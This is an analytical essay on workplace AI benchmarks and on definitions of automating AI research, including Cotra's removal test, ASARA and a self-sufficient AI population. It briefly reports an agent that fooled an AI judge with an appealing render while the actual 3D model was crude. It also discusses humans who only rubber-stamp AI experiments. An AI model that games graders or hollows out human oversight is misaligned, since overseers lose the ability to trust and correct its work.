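Some of the increase may be due to better working conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the original agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. In the July round they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it was satisfied or the money ran out. However, the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tried Claude Opus 4.5, and it still scored only about 4 percent. Better models must account for a good part of the rest. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is slightly harder to interpret, since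 Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. (The freelancers charged $633 on average, so both were cheap.)

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3 percent. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.33 percent. In one project that shows how this can happen, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but the judge, like the agent it was grading, is bad at operating that kind of software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is some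 reassurance about automated rankings like GDPval-AA, but its inflated pass rates are a good reason to distrust an automated claim that AI has caught up with people.

### Why one test shows parity and another shows failure

Two other tests help to explain the difference. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent has to find what it needs among files that include irrelevant ones from other projects, and an AI judge checks its answer against a list of required facts. Brand and Burnham compared the best scores in February 2026:

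| Test | Main kind of work | Average time for a person | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Research, writing and office documents | 7 hours | An expert prefers the AI's product or calls it a tie | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Finance, consulting and law | 2 hours | The answer contains the required facts | 30% |
| RLI | Design, 3D models, video and audio | 29 hours | A reasonable client would accept it as at least equal | 4% |

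Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* has since listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent. Mercor has revised the tasks since the earlier score of 30, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but the test is clearly no longer very hard for the best models.

Agents' Last Exam, which also consists of long professional assignments, is harder. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that the best set-up in June passed 26.2 percent overall. The pass rate on the hardest tier was 2.6 percent, apparently averaged over the systems tested. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2 on the same test, at about a twentieth of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK. The November scores include partial credit for unfinished work, so they aren't comparable with the June pass rates.

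Length can't be the main reason for the low RLI scores, although the projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks in the table, and its best score in February was less than half of GDPval's. Within RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. Models still fail to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a trained musician, but they can finish in minutes a digital illustration that would take a person hours.

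The type of product matters more. GDPval includes some video and design files, but most of its tasks end in text or an office document. RLI includes only projects whose results an evaluator can judge by looking or listening, which favours the work that models are worst at. For example, an agent that can't properly inspect its own animation won't notice that a figure's arm is detached. The agents also had to use free programs, because Photoshop and some of the usual design software don't run on the testers' Linux machines. On GDPval, appearance may have helped the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that Claude had higher win rates on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text, and suggests that neat layouts may have swayed the graders. That is possible, but the tasks differed as well as the formats.

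It is less obvious that RLI's acceptance standard is stricter than GDPval's. Both tests count a tie with the human as a success, but GDPval counts a usable product as a failure if the expert's was a little better. This was the most common verdict when GPT-5 lost, and a freelance client might have accepted many of those products. But a client who ordered a 3D model and a set of matching pictures will reject everything if the pictures don't match, even if each one is good. RLI's large, multi-part projects can fail this way more easily.

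Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. GDPval's experts wrote tasks that were typical of their jobs and supplied all the information needed. Mercor's process used AI to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much less like ordinary work this made them. Designers often want a test that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. A low score may therefore reflect the designers' preference for hard tasks more than the models' ability to do ordinary work.

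So neither 74 percent nor 15.8 percent is an estimate of the share of valuable work that AI does better than people. Such an estimate would need a representative sample of paid work, weighted by wages. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), comes closer to this than most studies. They took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that AI had improved gradually across a wide range of tasks, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so their sample also leaves out most of what a nurse or an electrician does.

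### Tasks without a workplace

In their review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and RLI would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions. In all three, the AI gets one set of instructions, works alone, and hands in a result. The instructions don't change partway through, and the AI doesn't have to ask what the client meant or know that the firm stopped offering a certain discount last year. They expect high scores to go with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as has already happened with programmers.

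Some direct evidence supports this argument. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval requests to less than half their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GPT-5 is now an old model, and newer ones may handle vague instructions better.

Epoch AI has since tested much newer models on its own work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI a set of tasks from his job, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to regular tasks across the organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged them by the standards it applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average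 of 65 percent of the available marks. The share of tasks completed may be lower, since a plan with two-thirds of the required elements may still be unusable. A follow-up a few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee.

This result comes from a single research organisation, Epoch AI, whose staff may have been biased because they were grading models that could replace them. But they know what the work requires, and the result fits Brand and Burnham's argument well. GPT-5.2 Pro had beaten professionals on GDPval, yet models released many months later still fell short when they had to find out for themselves what the job involved.

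### Whether the tests include AI research

GDPval contains no AI research, and none of its 44 occupations is a research scientist. The closest are software developers, followed by computer and information systems managers, who might run a team of engineers or a computing cluster. Project management specialists, industrial engineers and financial analysts share a few tasks with AI researchers, such as scheduling work and analysing data. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported in 2025 that graders usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to that of human software developers. This result is relevant to the coding part of AI research, but it is not evidence about how well the models choose which experiment to run.

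GDPval leaves out AI researchers because OpenAI ranked occupations by total wages, and there are too few AI researchers for their combined wages to rank highly. Even a score of 100 percent on GDPval would therefore not establish whether a model can do AI research.

RLI includes data analysis and web applications but excludes back-end development, the programming that a client never sees, because evaluators can't easily judge it on a web page. It also excludes teamwork. Both back-end development and teamwork are a large part of the job at an AI company. APEX-Agents has no technical work, although Mercor runs a separate software engineering test, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent. Epoch AI's tests are closer to AI research, since planning a research project is similar to its first stage.

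*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is a newer test that deliberately includes AI research. Kan, Megalaa and Patel think tasks should not be chosen by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models pay for themselves. Their eleven fields include software engineering, chip design and "recursive self-improvement", or AI that improves AI. When they published the test on November 2, the best model scored 12 percent overall, and GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead of the others on recursive self-improvement. Safety filters lowered some overall scores by stopping certain models from answering questions on subjects such as biology and hacking. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first.

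GDPx leaves out government, real estate and insurance, so it can't show whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work. GDPval covers a much wider range of paid work but leaves out AI research. To find out whether AI becomes able to automate AI research at the same time as it comes to outperform people at most valuable work, researchers have to combine broad tests like GDPval with separate tests of AI research.

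### From test scores to jobs

All these tests measure capability. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observed in February 2026 that models matched experts on GDPval, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. This could mean that GDPval misses what makes jobs hard, or that firms are slow to adopt models they could already use. Both explanations could be true, and the test scores can't show how much each contributes.

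AI's effects on work should appear early in freelancing, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that freelance work is being reorganised more than it is disappearing. Upwork earns its money from freelance work and OpenAI from AI, so both companies have an interest in that conclusion, though it may still be correct.

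A shortage of office jobs would be harder to trace to AI. Firms sometimes give a reason for a layoff, but they leave no record of why they never advertised a job. They also hire less when borrowing is expensive or when they hired too many people a few years earlier.

Even the size of such a shortage is uncertain when measured against an earlier trend. In a workforce of 40 million, overestimating trend growth by half a percentage point a year produces an apparent shortage of about a million jobs after five years, even if nothing has happened to the labour market. Better evidence would come from comparing similar firms that did and did not adopt AI, and checking whether hiring fell most in occupations where the models had become good enough to do the work.

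## What it means to automate the labour that builds AI

People use the word "automation" loosely, so anyone checking whether AI has taken over the work of building AI must first decide what would count. CSET applies "automated AI R&D" to any use of AI that speeds up progress, so a researcher who gets a chatbot to fix a bug is already doing it. It reserves "full automation" for a process that AI systems drive from end to end. Chan and colleagues also treat automation as a matter of degree, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything.

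How far AI research has been automated depends on which tasks AI does as well as how many. The obvious measure, a count of tasks from a list such as Epoch AI's, captures only how many. If AI does 95 of the 100 tasks in a research project, the count is 95 percent whether the other five hardly matter or include deciding what to investigate. In the first case AI has almost fully automated the project, but in the second the project may be impossible without people.

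### The removal test

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, avoids this problem in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She measures automation in a field by how much output would fall if no human could do any of the work.

Her main example is farming. If farmers had to give up tractors, weeders and tillers and work like medieval peasants, harvests would probably fall by well over 90 percent. But if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and the harvest would be zero. By this removal test, farming is not automated at all. Cotra thinks the same has always been true of every major sector of the economy.

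It may seem odd that removing the machines costs over 90 percent of the harvest and removing the people costs 100 percent, since the two losses add up to far more than the whole harvest. To see why they can, write f(H, M) for the output of people H working with machines M. Then

loss without people = 1 − f(0, M) / f(H, M)

loss without machines = 1 − f(H, 0) / f(H, M).

The losses add up to 100 percent only if f(0, M) + f(H, 0) = f(H, M), which means that people and machines produce as much separately as they do together. This is true of two berry pickers who gather 60 and 40 kilos. The sum is higher for a farm that produces 100 tonnes with people and machines, 5 with people alone and nothing with machines alone, because removing the people loses 100 percent of the output and removing the machines loses 95 percent. The sum is lower if either of two pumps can keep a cellar dry, because removing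 one of them makes no difference.

An AI company that would lose most of its speed without AI could still stop entirely if it had no people. Evidence that AI makes researchers much more productive therefore does not show that the company could do without them.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra distinguishes three stages. Machines reach adequacy in a field when they can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. They reach parity when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing all the people. They reach supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess is already at this last stage, because a computer wins the most games per dollar when it plays without human help.

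AI can reach parity even if it would make very little progress by itself. For example, a laboratory has reached parity if it would lose 97 percent of its progress without people and 98 percent without AI. Cotra expects people to remain better at many important subtasks when AI research first reaches parity.

The idea of removing the machines is also unclear for an AI company, which would have nothing to study without AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) solves this by comparing the loss of all the people with a return to the AI of 2020. In its version for AI research, "people" includes everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research, so the company can't replace its staff by hiring programmers from elsewhere.

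In early 2026 Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached even adequacy in AI research. She expected that if teams of AI agents replaced all the researchers and engineers, they would get "catastrophically stuck" and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, because agents could already run for a long time, write notes to each other and instruct other agents. Tens of thousands of them might eventually advance the field a little, after years of writing terrible code. Probably nobody would notice when AI reached adequacy, since no company would hand its research to systems that could only just manage it.

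Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She made this forecast well before GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so it is a poor guide to where AI stands now.

### Firing the technical staff

Under Cotra's working definition, published in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, AI research at the leading AI company is fully automated if firing all the technical staff would slow technical progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent. She gave full automation a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, though software engineering is only part of AI research.

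Cotra calls the 25 percent threshold "pretty arbitrary", and Redwood Research uses about 5 percent instead. Suppose that people working with the AI of 2020 made one unit of progress a year. With today's AI they make four, and the AI alone would make three. Firing the staff would slow progress by exactly 25 percent, so the company just misses Cotra's threshold, even though the AI alone is three times as fast as people were with the AI of 2020. To meet the 5 percent threshold, the AI alone would have to make more than 3.8 units a year.

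Now suppose that people and AI together make only 1.1 units and AI alone makes 1. Firing the staff would cut output by about 9 percent, so research is fully automated by Cotra's definition, but the AI alone is no faster than people were in 2020. The definition measures how much a company depends on its staff, not acceleration (how much faster AI improves than it did before).

The percentage is one of several arbitrary parts. Agents might make good progress for a month by following plans that the staff left behind, and then stop making progress, so the result depends on how long one waits. It also depends on the benchmarks, because it is easier to raise a score on a known test than to invent a better way of training models. Firing the technical staff also leaves the executives, who may still influence what the agents research.

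Cotra imagines that under full automation people would still set broad goals, such as finding training methods that need less data. Thousands of agents would pursue each goal and run the experiments by themselves. This fits her definition only if the agents, or somebody outside the technical staff, could set goals that were nearly as good. She warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

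The choice of threshold sometimes matters less. In early 2026, Redwood Research gave a 30 percent chance that AI research would reach parity by the end of 2028, and perhaps a 26 percent chance that it would meet the stricter 5 percent threshold by then. Redwood evidently expected little time to pass between the two.

### AI research and AI production

Cotra applies the three stages separately to AI research and to AI production (the physical side of the work), which gives six milestones. Research can reach supremacy before production reaches adequacy. In that case, people would only hinder the work at the AI company, but the supply of new chips would stop without them.

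Chip design is hard to classify because it is desk work, like AI research, but belongs to the chip industry. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) therefore divides the work of building AI into software, chip technology and chip production. Chip technology is the research and design done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. An AI without a body could in principle do this work, but it would need robots to build a chip factory. CSET includes both the design and the manufacture of better hardware in "AI R&D". People who say that AI R&D is automated may therefore disagree about whether that includes work on hardware.

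Cotra expects AI to reach parity in research before parity in production. She thinks an AI that emerged from automated research could learn new skills, including how to operate robots and run mines, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. Some participants in CSET's workshop thought that AI good enough to automate AI research would obviously succeed at many other things, while others expected it to need costly data from each new field. Redwood Research reports Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production.

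### An AI population that could survive alone

Cotra has also proposed a stricter standard, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To survive, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. They might make their first extra copies by using their existing chips more efficiently, but further growth would require new hardware. Robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centres and power plants. A growing population of AI systems would need new sources of energy and raw materials, and would have to cope with pollution from its own industry and with disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

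This condition is stricter than adequacy in AI production because it removes everybody, including people in the industries that supply chip factories and power plants. It also requires growth, whereas adequacy requires only some output, so a system that only kept its data centre running for five years on spare parts would not qualify.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how soon this could happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many physical jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of the work, somebody still has to be there. He also points out that much of the knowledge used in a chip factory isn't in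 any textbook. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because doing so is profitable, or that AI will be able to work it out by trial and error.

Cotra suggests tracking how many people the AI population needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. This number would be more useful than a yes-or-no answer on whether AI is self-sufficient, because that answer would be "no" whether AI needed fifty million people or fifty.

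### Forethought's automated researchers

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, defines full automation as AI being able to substitute for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. It introduces the term ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", for such AI. The definition covers only remote work, so a system could qualify without being able to build or repair machines.

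Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, found this too vague for a calculation. An AI company could automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better system or with a million much better ones, and the effects would be very different. They therefore stipulated that ASARA can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. That multiplies the labour available for research by

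30 × 30 = 900.

A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 artificial ones, doing as much thinking as 900,000 people. If the original researchers stayed, they would do about 0.1 percent of the total thinking. Firing them would hardly slow progress unless they had a skill that the AI lacked. So this definition goes well beyond Cotra's 25 percent threshold. The company would still have a limited number of chips for experiments, so research would not become 900 times faster.

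Davidson and Houlden say definitions of ASARA could range from a tenfold to a hundred-thousandfold increase in research labour, and that AI will pass through the whole range as it improves. They don't claim that 30 is the natural choice. They also recognise that real AI systems will have different strengths from human researchers, so ASARA only has to speed up progress as much as 30 fast copies of each person would.

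Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a simpler test in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He defines "no-human-involved AI R&D" as a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor autonomously, and he thinks this is at least 60 percent likely by the end of 2028. People may still be involved under this definition, as long as the system does not need them.

### Three hard cases

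These definitions mostly agree when AI does none or all of the work, but they differ in intermediate cases such as the following three possible laboratories. In the first, AI writes nearly all the code, but people choose every experiment. In the second, AI could do all the research, but a rule reserves the work for people. In the third, the one remaining person only approves what AI proposes.

| Measure | People choose every experiment | AI is able but not allowed | One person approves |
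|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all the code | Automated | Not automated | Automated |
| AI drives the whole process | Not automated | Not automated | Automated, apart from the approval |
| AI could do all the research alone | Depends on how well AI would choose | Automated | Automated, if the approver adds nothing |
| Firing the staff slows progress by less than 25% | Depends on how well AI would choose | Automated, if the rule lapses when people leave | Automated, unless the approver prevents costly mistakes |
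| AI could survive without people | Not automated | Not automated | Not automated |

The laboratory where people choose the experiments can pass one version of the removal test and fall far short of another. Suppose it has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and 20 of those that people choose lead to an improvement. If AI chose them, only 5 would. Without people, the laboratory would lose 75 percent of its progress, far too much for full automation. Without AI, people would have to write the code themselves and might manage only 10 experiments, of which 2 would succeed, a loss of 90 percent. Because this loss is larger, the laboratory has reached parity, even though AI's choices lead to only a quarter as many improvements as people's. AI working alone would have to find more than 15 improvements a month to meet Cotra's threshold, and more than 19 to meet the 5 percent threshold.

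Choosing well was still a serious weakness for AI in early 2026. When Redwood Research tried to automate small safety projects, the biggest obstacle was that AI made poor choices or mistook poor results for good ones. It could often compensate by being much more thorough, which included doing a lot of work of little value. That is reasonable when experiments need little compute, but not when each one ties up thousands of chips. CSET similarly distinguishes engineering tasks, such as writing code and fixing bugs, from scientific tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which deserve computing power. It considers AI research fully automated only when AI does both.

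In the laboratory where AI is able to do the research but not allowed to, the result of the removal test depends on whether the rule stays in force after the people leave. If it does, nobody is allowed to do the research and progress stops. But Cotra's thought experiment replaces the people with teams of AI agents, which implies that the agents are allowed to do the work, and on that reading the laboratory passes. It also passes Clark's test and Forethought's original definition, since both depend on ability. Davidson and Houlden's calculation wouldn't apply to it, because they assume that the company has deployed ASARA and that progress never pauses for safety checks or legal review.

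Whether a company currently allows AI to do the work matters less for research than for production. An AI company that already has the chips and models could lift a ban on AI doing research and have it running experiments the same day, but a power company that had never let AI operate its plants would first have to obtain the robots. Cotra therefore made self-sufficiency depend on deployment as well as ability, since AI that could run the power grid with robots might not survive if nobody had built the robots. She thinks regulation, culture and physical obstacles will probably delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because the companies have strong reasons to automate themselves.

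The laboratory with one approver is the hardest to classify, because "merely approves" can describe very different jobs. If she accepts everything, she contributes nothing, and the laboratory has reached supremacy. Removing her would slightly raise output because the AI would no longer wait for her. If she stops one disastrous training run a year, she may be worth more than her old colleagues combined. If the software won't start an experiment without her password, losing her suddenly would halt everything, even if she had never read a proposal.

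Chan and colleagues provide a way to tell these jobs apart by defining oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Someone who approves 1,000 experiments in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which is hardly long enough to understand it. She may also lose the detailed knowledge she needs to spot errors, since she no longer writes code or runs experiments herself. But AI could leave fuller records than human researchers do, and other AI tools could help her check them.

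The removal test measures only research output, so even a careful approver may look useless under it. If she rejects a dangerous experiment that would have raised benchmark scores, she makes the laboratory slower and safer. AI research at that laboratory might have reached supremacy by Cotra's definition, but the company could still have a good reason to keep her for safety.

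## Whether outperforming people at valuable work implies automating AI research

Written out in full, the argument from the economic-value criterion to automated AI research consists of five statements:

1. Building AI is economically valuable work.
2. An AI system outperforms people at most economically valuable work.
3. So it outperforms people at building AI.
4. So AI companies no longer need people to build AI.
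5. So AI systems in fact do the labour that builds AI.

Statement 1 is true, since AI companies pay their researchers very well, and statement 2 is the criterion itself. Each of the other three needs support beyond the statements before it.

### From most work to the work of building AI

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and AI research is a very small part of paid work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. An AI that outperformed people at everything except R&D would therefore outperform them at about 95 percent of work, measured by wages. AI research is a small part even of R&D. If 10,000 AI researchers earned $1 million each, they would receive $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the more than $10 trillion that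 Americans earn in total, so an AI could outperform people at 99.9 percent of work by the same measure without being able to do AI research.

This does not make statement 3 false. It holds for an AI that masters AI research early but not for one that masters it late, and we can't tell from the criterion alone which kind we have. When applied to AI production, the statement is also false of any AI that can't do physical work, however good it is at everything else.

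### From better workers to no people

If outperforming people at AI research means only that an AI is better at most of the tasks, the company still depends on people for the rest. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, since a model can easily produce a thousand ideas but somebody has to recognise the good ones. A PhD student said this may be hard for models to learn because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data.

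AI researchers also give very different forecasts for tasks and for jobs. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some researchers in the autumn of 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks, but only by 2116 for occupations. If a job is just a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close, so the gap of almost 70 years may come from the wording. Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks".

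The dates themselves deserve little weight because they moved so much between surveys. A year earlier, the combined forecasts had been 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations.

People can remain useful even if AI outperforms them at every task, because chips limit how many copies of a model can run. Suppose that each experiment needs one design and one check. In a day, an AI copy can produce 10 designs or 10 checks, while a person can produce 1 design or 5 checks. A company with 100 copies and no staff would have half of them design and half check, completing 500 experiments a day. If the company also has 100 people, they can do 500 checks a day, so 75 copies can design while 25 do the remaining checks, and the company completes 750 experiments. Removing the people would reduce output by a third, which is more than Cotra's definition of full automation allows, even though the AI outperforms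 people at both tasks.

With 1,000 copies, the same 100 people raise output only from 5,000 experiments to 5,250, so removing them reduces output by less than 5 percent. AI that is better at every task therefore makes people dispensable only when there are enough copies to do all the work. AI research could plausibly meet this condition. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that when AI research reaches parity, AI will supply the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do the work today. The number would be lower if the company needed most of its chips for experiments.

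AI may also be able to replace people even if it does badly on a list of the tasks they perform. Epoch AI points out, in presenting its list of research tasks, that human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might not need to if they can share information in some other way. Future systems might even improve AI in ways that look nothing like present research.

### From what AI could do to what it does

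A company may go on employing people for its research even if it no longer needs them, and estimates of how long this would last vary widely. The forum comment *I think the gap between AI R&D being 99% automatable and being actually automated will be approximately one day* gives one estimate in its title. The case for this estimate is that companies will automate the work gradually, so only a small step will remain at 99 percent. Another participant in the discussion thought the industrial and information revolutions pointed to about a decade, give or take five years, because the people AI would replace would resist.

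The historical comparison is weaker for AI research than for most work. The makers of a new loom or accounting program had to persuade thousands of other firms to buy it and reorganise around it, whereas an AI company owns the system it develops and decides how to use it. According to CSET, leading companies already use new models in their own research before releasing them. One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to try to remove people "by all means" once people became the bottleneck.

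A delay of a day is probably too short. *Building AI Research Fleets* argues that research institutions will have to reorganise around AI's weaknesses, much as factories had to develop new management and quality control before assembly lines worked well. For example, someone has to decide how thousands of agents share chips and which results to recheck. A delay of months, or perhaps a year or two, seems more likely than either extreme. The delay would probably be longer for AI production, which needs robots.

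### Whether general ability carries over

The argument would be much stronger if an AI that could do most kinds of work could usually do the rest. Firms often hire capable graduates expecting them to learn jobs they have never done, and an AI that had learned hundreds of occupations in the same way could probably learn AI research too. But a collection of specialised programs, like MIRI's "Kludge AI", could meet the criterion even if none of them could learn a new occupation.

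The kind of work an AI already does well also matters. In interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of 25 participants described a path on which AI first gets good at programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. One researcher at a leading company thought that a model that was really good at coding would already be almost very good at machine-learning research. This is plausible because coding is part of that research, whereas excellence at bookkeeping would be much weaker evidence that an AI could do it.

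Even skill at coding may carry over to AI research less than it seems to. One suggestion in the discussion of Redwood Research's essay on very large software tasks is that a giant team could do many of these tasks even if each member knew little about the project. To rebuild an existing program, a worker can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, make a small repair and rerun the test. Thousands of such repairs add up to a program that would have taken one person months. A researcher deciding what to investigate next has no original to copy and often no quick test. She is also trying to do something nobody has done before, so an AI has fewer examples to learn from than it would for an established job.

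General ability therefore makes it more likely that an AI that meets the criterion can also do AI research, but doesn't guarantee it. Much depends on whether AI research is harder or easier for AI than the work it has already mastered.

### The case that most jobs fall before research

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research. In their view, people expect research to be automated early because they picture it as abstract reasoning, which recent models do best. Erdil and Barnett used O*NET, the American database of occupations, to find out how much of a researcher's work is abstract reasoning.

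They took the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists and judged whether a worker could do each one with purely linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities, including coding and writing reports. Six passed this test: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, advising physicians, and conferring with health departments. The other eight include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. The six make up 43 percent of the tasks, or 40 percent when weighted by O*NET's importance ratings.

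Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that need physical presence. They concluded that much of research consists of physical work and managing complicated projects. An AI that could do all this would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with people, manage long projects and handle equipment. Many routine jobs require only some of these abilities, so AI should be able to do those jobs sooner.

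The labels are guesses, as Erdil and Barnett say of their own 14, and some are debatable. They decided that planning and directing medical studies takes more than abstract reasoning but that conferring with health departments does not. A bigger problem is that medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who don't handle tissue or toxic materials. The tasks under O*NET's nearest heading don't help much. One of the 15 is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which, as Epoch AI complains, could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's own list is more useful. It includes watching a training run for signs of trouble, restoring it when something goes wrong, and keeping a large computing cluster working. A person can do nearly all of this from a desk, apart from replacing broken hardware.

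The O*NET exercise is thus good evidence that AI will be slow to take over science as a whole, but weaker evidence about AI research. The remaining argument is that an AI researcher, like a project manager, needs to pursue long projects, use many programs and work with colleagues. An AI that could do these things well enough for research could probably do them well enough for many other office jobs.

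In 2023, AI researchers seemed to agree that their own kind of work would be among the last to be automated. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the natural and social sciences, with 77. Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, but to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper only in 19. These opinions were not very stable, since AI Impacts reports that respondents expected the job of AI researcher to become fully automatable a quarter of a century earlier than those surveyed in 2022 did. People may also overestimate how difficult their own job is for a machine, because they know its complications better than those of other jobs.

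### The case that AI research falls early

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI doesn't have to do everything to have enormous effects, because doing AI research is enough. He considers this research a fairly straightforward job that people can do entirely on a computer. He points out that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple, such as adding a layer's input to its output, or correcting a mistake in how earlier researchers had balanced model size against the amount of data.

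An idea that takes one line to write down may still be very hard to pick out from thousands of others. Aschenbrenner himself describes an intern who kept suggesting experiments to a senior researcher, who would reply that he could already predict the results. Aschenbrenner expects AI to acquire this kind of judgment from the whole literature and every experiment a company has run. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, but he thinks this would delay full automation by a couple of years at most.

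High pay also favours automating AI research early, even if the work is no easier than other desk work. An AI worker that costs $300,000 a year to run would save money if it replaced a researcher on $1 million but lose money if it replaced an accountant on $100,000, even if it did both jobs equally well. One participant in the interviews by Field and colleagues guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Pay would matter less as AI became cheaper to run, but the first systems able to do such jobs may well be expensive.

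Exceptional ability is also worth more in research than in most jobs. Aschenbrenner thinks that some researchers make ten times as much progress as others with the same computing power. A good bookkeeper already gets the accounts right, so a brilliant one can't improve on them nearly as much. An AI with occasional brilliant ideas and many bad ones could therefore be valuable in research long before anyone would trust it with accounts. If one idea in twenty works and tests are cheap, a laboratory can try them all and keep the good one, whereas a hospital can't accept nineteen failed operations for one success. This advantage shrinks when each test needs a large training run, because nineteen failures are then very expensive.

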